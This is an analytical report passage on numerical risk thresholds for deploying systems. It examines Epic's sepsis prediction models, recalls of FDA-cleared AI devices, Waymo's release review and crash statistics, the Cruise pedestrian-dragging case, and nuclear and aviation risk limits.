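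Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before use, and that Michigan's alert level suited a team willing to accept more false alarms to catch more cases. A higher level would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67 percent of cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it covers every possible level. Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, because refitting a model to a hospital's own patients can change how it ranks them by risk, and therefore its AUROC.

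The two sides had also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The ammonia analysts similarly disagreed about what counted as a catastrophic rupture, and more data would not have settled either dispute.

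The sepsis model was one of several Epic tools that did worse when tested elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of outside studies of Epic's tools.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC from Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
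| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost the same in outside testing, so a developer's estimate can remain accurate elsewhere. The figure for end-of-life care fell, perhaps partly because two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer. The third, which covered more than 200,000 older adults, found 0.82.

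Results also varied so much between hospitals that no hospital could have predicted its own from an average or any other single figure. All eleven data sets behind the sepsis figure came from Michigan or from one network of nine hospitals, and within that network the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's own range).

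### Version 2 and local testing

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train the model on local data, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after each had tuned the model and put it into use. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new model performed better than the old one at every site.

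To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60 percent | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent | 30 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent | 15 percent |
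| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent | 10 percent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent | 20 percent |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert level of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than at Oregon or Emory. The share depends on how common sepsis is:

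correct share of alerts = aq / [aq + (1 − b)(1 − q)]

Here a is the sensitivity, b is the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model doesn't flag), and q is the share of patients with sepsis. At Oregon, a was 0.60, b was 0.88 and q was 0.064, so about 25 percent of alerts would be right. With the same a and b but MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 0.018, about 8 percent would be right. A gate based on AUROC would therefore rank these hospitals differently from one based on false alarms.

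The last column of the table matters because the other figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores in that period. If these patients count as misses, we calculate that the alert level that catches 60 percent of the other cases would catch only 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory.

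Wong and colleagues still considered the number of alerts a problem. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts. The researchers recommended that every hospital test the model on its own patients. All four sites had tuned the model, so they couldn't say how it performs without tuning. They also did not design the study to test whether the model saves lives.

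Local testing would answer the objection that a figure from one hospital doesn't apply to another, but each site would have to pay for its own test. Epic reported that 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 four years after the Michigan result, so the published estimates had not persuaded everyone to replace it. Some may have found that it works well for them, since its AUROC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems.

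### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

No regulator has randomly assigned devices to be tested or left untested, so the nearest substitute is to compare authorised devices whose FDA summaries report clinical validation with those whose summaries don't. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024.

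Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers began 79 of those recalls (43 percent) within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that came through the same FDA route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

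The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers, which does not refute them. The link between validation and recalls could still have other explanations.

Public companies made 53 percent of the devices and accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors might press these companies to launch too early. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give more users the chance to notice a fault. The estimate for validation adjusts for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. The 2020 cutoff adjusts only crudely for age, because it groups a device cleared in January 2020 with one cleared in 2024, though the earlier device's manufacturer had about four more years to recall it. The listed adjustments don't include sales or whether the device has hardware that can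 break.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, adjusted for hardware and for each device's time on the market. Their 903 devices overlap heavily with the earlier sample, so this is a second analysis of much the same records.

| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6 percent |
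| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8 percent |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2 percent |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1 percent |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 12.1 percent |

Without adjustment, devices with no clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. But hardware made a bigger difference. Hardware alone would produce the same threefold gap if 57 percent of the devices without a study contained hardware and 5 percent of those with one did. A smaller imbalance would explain part of the gap.

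The gap in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study nearly disappears after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. We calculate that the recall rate is about 1.3 times as high without a study. For devices with missing information, they reported a ratio of 1.39, with a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no effect. They still counted this as a higher risk because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1.

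However, their method may have removed some of the real effect. It adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the harm from skipping the study. The method also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false discoveries. The true ratio could therefore be well above 1.3, but only 43 of the devices had been recalled, which is too few to estimate how far above.

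Even a reliable link to recalls would be an uncertain guide to harm. A recall requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to the device. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who then dies, the hospital may never connect the death to the model. A company that monitors its products closely may recall them more often and injure fewer people. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their data would omit dangerous errors corrected that way. Of the 182 recalls, 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards, which a study of diagnostic accuracy would be unlikely to reveal.

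The comparison is also only loosely related to measuring risk. A manufacturer may have tested a device without describing the test in the FDA's public summary, and a reported clinical study may include an accuracy figure without an estimate of how much harm the errors cause. The recall records fit the view that testing before sale prevents some failures, but they don't show how many it prevents or whether patients are better off than before the devices existed.

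### How the FDA decides

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The route doesn't require a prospective test on patients, whereas new drugs need clinical trials before approval.

A 510(k) review compares a new device with an older one, while a quantified gate would compare the new device's estimated risk with a threshold or with care that uses no device. When each device is compared with the one before it, small losses in performance can add up. Suppose the first device detects 90 percent of tumours, and reviewers treat a rate 2 percentage points lower as equivalent. After five generations, a device that detects only 80 percent could pass. The FDA has no such fixed margin, and later devices may well be better than earlier ones.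 But Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many older devices never had rigorous clinical testing, so equivalence to them doesn't establish that a new device is safe.

A manufacturer whose device has no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo route, but must demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness independently. The FDA reserves a more demanding review, premarket approval, mainly for the highest-risk devices. In both, reviewers weigh a device's benefits against its risks for its intended use, rather than applying one acceptable level of estimated harm to all devices.

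A further difficulty is that manufacturers can change software after clearance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan with numerical pass marks works as a small deployment gate for updates. However, the marks usually concern the software's performance in tests, and the comparison of Transpara versions shows that an update can improve one measure while leaving another unchanged.

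The FDA finalised guidance at the end of 2024 to simplify the approval of AI devices, but TechTarget noted that its recommendations are not binding. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote that the agency's guidance still recommended prospective trials without requiring them, even for high-risk technologies.

Lee and colleagues suggested requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Temporary clearances would let patients benefit from good devices while manufacturers collect evidence, but would also expose some patients to bad ones. The FDA would have to decide what counts as confirmation. If it required manufacturers to show fewer missed cancers or deaths, many could never enrol enough patients, as the calculation for MASAI suggests. Good performance at several new hospitals is a more practical standard, and testing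 for it would have revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

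## Driverless cars in release decisions and crash records

Driverless taxis produce evidence about injuries much faster than most medical devices do, because a large fleet drives millions of miles a week and its operator must report its crashes. Most of this evidence is about Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in more than ten American cities. It publishes its mileage and has described the review that new software must pass before release.

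### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) listed the twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, uses to decide whether a system is ready for the road.

| Criterion | What reviewers assess | Basis for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and misuse | Risk targets, and judgement about how thorough the analysis was |
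| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Mostly judgement, on a risk scale |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Pass or fail, and judgement about the risk of any failures |
| Collision avoidance | Responses when other road users create a danger | Minimum scores |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | Comparison with human drivers, and judgement about confidence |
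| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| Traffic rules | Compliance with the law | Minimum scores and target rates, and a review of sample events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Mostly judgement, informed by scores |
| High severity | Situations most likely to cause serious injury | Coverage and performance figures, and judgement about unknown situations |
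| Conservative severity | The worst plausible result of each software bug | A decision on every bug |
| Risk management | Known gaps between intended and actual behaviour | A likelihood and severity scale, and deadlines |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service | Mostly judgement |

The predicted crash rate comes from real crashes and near misses, together with simulations of how events could have gone differently. Waymo compares this rate with that of human drivers. For collision avoidance, it can use a stricter benchmark, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.

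Waymo's reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement, and no criterion formally outranks the others. They use judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet calculate a complete numerical total of the risks. The process is therefore not a strict deployment gate, which would compare one estimated risk with one threshold. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

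Each method has an owner, who reports how the new release performed. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets and the release. The staff who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions on where the cars drive, in what weather, and for how many miles. Suppose testing cannot rule out a dangerous fault that appears once in a million miles. If the Board first allows only 100,000 miles, the fault has about a 10 percent chance of appearing. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would encounter it about twice a week. A gradual release therefore limits the harm from an error in the risk estimate, though it also means the fault will probably not appear in the first stage.

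### The crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction in crashes compared with human drivers. Those that caused an injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

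In September 2026, Waymo extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June. It reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. More detailed figures are available for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The table, taken from Waymo's safety data page, gives the injury crashes in the main categories, regardless of fault.

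| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96 percent |
| Front of one vehicle hits rear of another | 139 | 73 | −48 percent |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97 percent |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 57 | 11 | −81 percent |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84 percent |
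| Secondary crash | 46 | 19 | −59 percent |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84 percent |

We calculate from the published totals that Waymo had about 156 injury crashes up to March, compared with 863 expected from the human benchmark. If that benchmark is right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 percent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, we calculate about 3 instead of 50, with an interval of 82 to 99 percent. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain either reduction.

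### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo has a commercial interest in a favourable result and supplies the mileage figures itself. But it must report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. For exaggerated mileage to explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure.

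The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. We calculate that the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 136 others.

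IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The two comparisons differ more when broken down by city.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, up to March 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −72 percent | −76 percent |
| San Francisco | −90 percent | −35 percent |
| Los Angeles | −62 percent | −71 percent |
| Austin | −79 percent | +4 percent |

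IIHS had little data for Austin. In San Francisco, part of the gap probably comes from including crashes without injuries, and part may come from the benchmark. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy. Its San Francisco benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.03 in Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would have had about 81 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

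Human drivers often fail to report crashes. Waymo assumes, based on a federal estimate, that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and it raises the human benchmark accordingly. We calculate that without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 73 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any under-reporting there makes its cars look worse by comparison.

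*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the share of crashes of each type. Its results are consistent with a large reduction in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a comparison of shares can't show whether the total fell.

These results apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars have driven. The benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. A regulator therefore can't use the record to judge how they would perform on an icy country road.

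Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. Even no deaths in 270 million miles would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With two deaths over that distance, the plausible range would be 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, from far below the average to more than twice it. The large fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, but fatal crashes may have different causes.

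Driverless taxis can increase total driving because they make new journeys possible and drive empty between passengers. But at Waymo's reported injury-crash rate, total injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than 5.5 times as far as people would have driven without them.

### Insurance claims and economic loss

Crash counts don't show how much money crashes cost. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which are requests for compensation for damage or injury. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues reported the latest results in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), which covers 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the reductions in claims.

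| Type of claim | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of the newest cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | −88 percent | −86 percent |
| Bodily injury | −92 percent | −90 percent |

The comparison with newer cars is useful because many of them have automatic braking or other features that prevent crashes. Those features evidently account for little of the difference. The Waymo cars had nine property claims and two injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims compared with all drivers could, by our calculation, be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent.

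This study is the most direct evidence that Waymo's cars reduce economic loss, but it measures the number of claims, not their cost. If the average claim against Waymo cost three times as much as one against an ordinary driver, the saving on property damage would be 64 percent instead of 88 percent. Liability claims also exclude damage to Waymo's own cars, whose sensors are expensive and, according to IIHS, can break in minor impacts. They don't cover what Waymo spends on testing, remote staff and development either. The study therefore supports the claim that the cars impose smaller losses on other people, but it doesn't show that measuring their risk saves money overall.

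Waymo says the study is still under peer review, and the study isn't fully independent because Waymo was involved in it. However, Swiss Re has a reason to be careful, because an insurer that underestimates risk loses money.

### A good record doesn't prove that the review works

Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. They provide much less evidence about whether the release review caused this, because the cars might have been just as safe if Waymo's engineers had released every version they considered finished.

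Suppose engineers produce twenty versions of the software, all much safer than human drivers. If a review approves all twenty, the crash record will be excellent, but the review will have prevented no harm. If five of the twenty had been dangerous and the review had stopped them, the public record might look the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which versions failed the review and how many crashes those versions would have caused.

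Favarò and colleagues reported that a single event has sometimes blocked a deployment or led Waymo to restrict one already under way, so the review can change a decision. They did not report how many versions were rejected or estimate how much harm was avoided. The review could also improve safety without rejecting any versions, because engineers who expect a strict test may fix more faults beforehand.

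Waymo could test part of the claim by publishing a predicted crash rate before each release and comparing it with the later record. Accurate predictions would show that analysts can estimate this kind of risk well enough to use the estimates in release decisions. The number of crashes alone doesn't show this, because the crash rate can be low even when the prediction was badly wrong.

### Cruise and the hazard after the collision

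In 2023, Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in similar conditions, and 74 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

Chen and Shladover (2024) later reached the opposite conclusion in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Using state and federal records of driving in San Francisco, they found that Cruise had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers, while Waymo had a lower one. They had only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise, and the result depends on which human drivers they chose for comparison and how completely those drivers' crashes were recorded. Still, the disagreement shows that a regulator should not have relied on Cruise's figure alone.

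On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

An average crash rate counts this event as one collision and doesn't reveal the separate hazard that the car might fail to detect a person underneath it and drive on. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, we calculate only a 1 to 10 percent chance of such a collision in the first million miles. Engineers could have tested what the car did after hitting someone without waiting for it to happen on the road, but a better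 human benchmark would not have revealed this hazard.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash cannot account for the whole loss. Still, the case shows that a failure can cost far more than the insurance claim.

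Two of Waymo's criteria are relevant to this kind of hazard. Under the system safety criterion, reviewers consider the worst plausible result of each fault. Under the high-severity criterion, they look for dangerous situations that earlier tests did not include. Reviewers may still miss the right situation, but both criteria are more likely to reveal a rare fault than an average over a million miles is.

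### School buses and other faults found after release

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove on too soon. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports 19 violations in Austin. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo said that the problem had caused no injuries.

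The fault came from a feature meant to keep traffic moving. The software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, according to Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. After a car stopped for a bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move. Waymo's review has separate criteria for impeded progress and traffic rules, and here a feature meant to prevent impeded progress led to traffic violations.

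The recall covers software that Waymo first released on 20 August 2025, three months after it published its criteria. That version had presumably passed the review. But NHTSA, the federal agency for vehicle safety, opened an investigation that October because of one incident, and it thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week.

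School-bus violations would hardly affect Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers, even if some of them injured children. The 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta amount to about one per million miles, assuming they occurred over roughly three months of driving by the whole fleet. If one violation in 100 seriously injured a child, we calculate that Waymo's rate of serious crashes would rise by about three quarters, but its reported advantage would fall only from 94 to about 90 percent. The comparison could therefore remain very favourable while the cars posed a preventable danger to children.

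Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. A software recall usually means an update rather than a return to the factory. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district recorded at least five more violations after being told the problem was fixed. The NTSB, the independent federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents there from January 2026.

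NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked. Most of the reported violations took place after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The update may have reduced the rate of violations without ending them, but the counts alone can't show whether the rate fell, because the number of cars and the attention to the problem also changed.

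Human error may have contributed to at least one of the later incidents. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary of other news coverage, reports that a car passed a bus in January 2026 after a remote worker gave it wrong information. A risk estimate for the software alone would not cover such an error.

The same summary describes other problems that did not necessarily cause injuries:

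- In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. They delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars.
- In April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio drove into a flooded road after detecting that the water might be too deep.
- In spring 2026, cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, which led to another recall.

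Delaying the emergency vehicle could have led to a death, but no crash database would have linked the death to Waymo. These faults are evidence against using the crash rate as the only measure of safety, though they don't cancel the measured fall in injuries.

NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Head Topics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that the girl had minor injuries. Data on how often the average driver hits a child would not show whether a careful driver would have gone slower at drop-off time.

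### What the law asks of a driverless car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make the roads safer overall. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

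Waymo intends to operate in London, but its American crash record doesn't directly show whether its cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Its benchmark is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has good figures for the crashes and mileage of unimpaired drivers alone. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's 82 percent reduction would become 64 percent. Its cars would still easily meet the standard on injuries, but a car only 10 percent safer than the average driver would not.

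The British Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. This matters because the regulator's estimate depends heavily on the company's data, as the Cruise case showed.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A low average crash rate doesn't excuse such a defect, so Waymo had to fix the school-bus fault even though its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. Federal regulators usually act after the cars are on the road, but states can require permission first. California requires a driverless taxi company to get approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public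 Utilities Commission.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but as of July 2026 did not require them to report mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. A federal rule that allowed only driverless cars with a lower crash rate than human drivers would need data that the government does not collect.

European Union rules come closer to a numerical threshold. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. To show that its cars meet this limit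 under the rule for failure-free testing, a company would need 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

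## What quantified gates did in nuclear power, aviation and banking

Regulators set numerical risk limits for reactors, airliners and banks long before anyone proposed one for driverless cars. Each industry therefore offers decades of evidence on how such limits work, including when a company calculates the figure that constrains it.

### Core-damage frequency

For a nuclear plant, the central figure is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's fuel overheats and suffers serious damage. Nobody can measure this at a single plant, so analysts build it up from events they can observe. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would defeat the safety systems. The frequency is then

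F = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₙqₙ

where f is how often a starting event happens per year and q is the probability that the safety systems fail to cope with it.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 2,500, which contributes 1 in 50,000 per year to the total. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators, such as bad maintenance, the contribution is nearly six times as large.

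Shared causes of this kind spoiled an early attempt to calculate the risk. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired a company in the 1960s to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million per year down to 1 in 10 million billion. At the lowest figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission decided not to rely on the estimates.

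In 1972 it began a larger study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to combine fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing record of plant operation. The resulting report, WASH-1400, was published in 1975 and was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

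The Commission had wanted reassuring figures, and its chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, acknowledges in a history that the study's summary stated its low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified. Outside reviewers in 1978 praised the study's methods but found that it had considerably understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures.

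Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, and ambiguous instruments misled operators into shutting off pumps they needed. WASH-1400 had studied reactors of other designs and had not predicted this sequence. But it had found that small coolant leaks mattered more than engineers had thought, and the accident began with one. As with the ammonia store, the analysis was more useful for showing which accidents deserved attention than for estimating how often they would happen in total.

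In 1995, the NRC called for wider use of risk assessment alongside its existing engineering rules. Under its 1998 guidance, a plant owner who wants to change the plant's licensed design or operation can calculate how much the change would raise the core-damage frequency. The NRC normally treats an increase below 1 in a million per year as very small, and normally won't consider one above 1 in 100,000 per year. This works like a deployment gate, except that the change must also preserve safety margins and layers of backup.

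The owner calculates the figure and the NRC reviews it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that the NRC required these calculations without setting minimum standards for them, and that the calculations ignored the danger from spent fuel. In 2004, the NRC issued guidance on the technical adequacy of the calculations.

### Whether reactors became safer

The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years implies about one so far. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. We calculate an 8 percent chance of three or more if the estimate is right. This suggests that the estimate is too low for the world's reactors, but doesn't rule it out. WASH-1400 studied only two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The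 United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700 reactor-years.

The tsunami at Fukushima led to three meltdowns, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives a total of five. A risk figure for one reactor does not account for an event that also disables the reactors next to it.

Lower estimates are even harder to check. In *Severe Core Damage Frequency and Insights from CANDU 6*, Santamaura, Nguyen and colleagues calculated 6.1 severe core-damage accidents per million years for a Korean plant, counting only those that start inside the plant. By the rule for failure-free testing, confirming that rate would take about 490,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's reactors together would need more than a thousand years to accumulate that many reactor-years.

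With 15 more years of data, a 1990 NRC study of five plants estimated lower risks than WASH-1400 had. But a lower calculated risk can come from better data as well as safer plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry also created an organisation to inspect its own plants, trained operators on better simulators and redesigned control rooms. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, before the NRC's 1995 policy. These reforms reached the whole industry at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group for isolating the effect of quantification.

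The best evidence for a separate effect comes from particular hazards. The risk assessment WASH-1400 identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to core damage. The NRC did not make a rule to deal with it until 1988, 13 years later, and nobody knows how many accidents the rule has prevented.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. If an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, the share for each is

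(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The manufacturer shows by analysis that each failure meets its limit, and the regulator reviews the work. Less severe failures have looser limits. A "hazardous" failure may happen at most about once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one at most about once in 100,000. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is.

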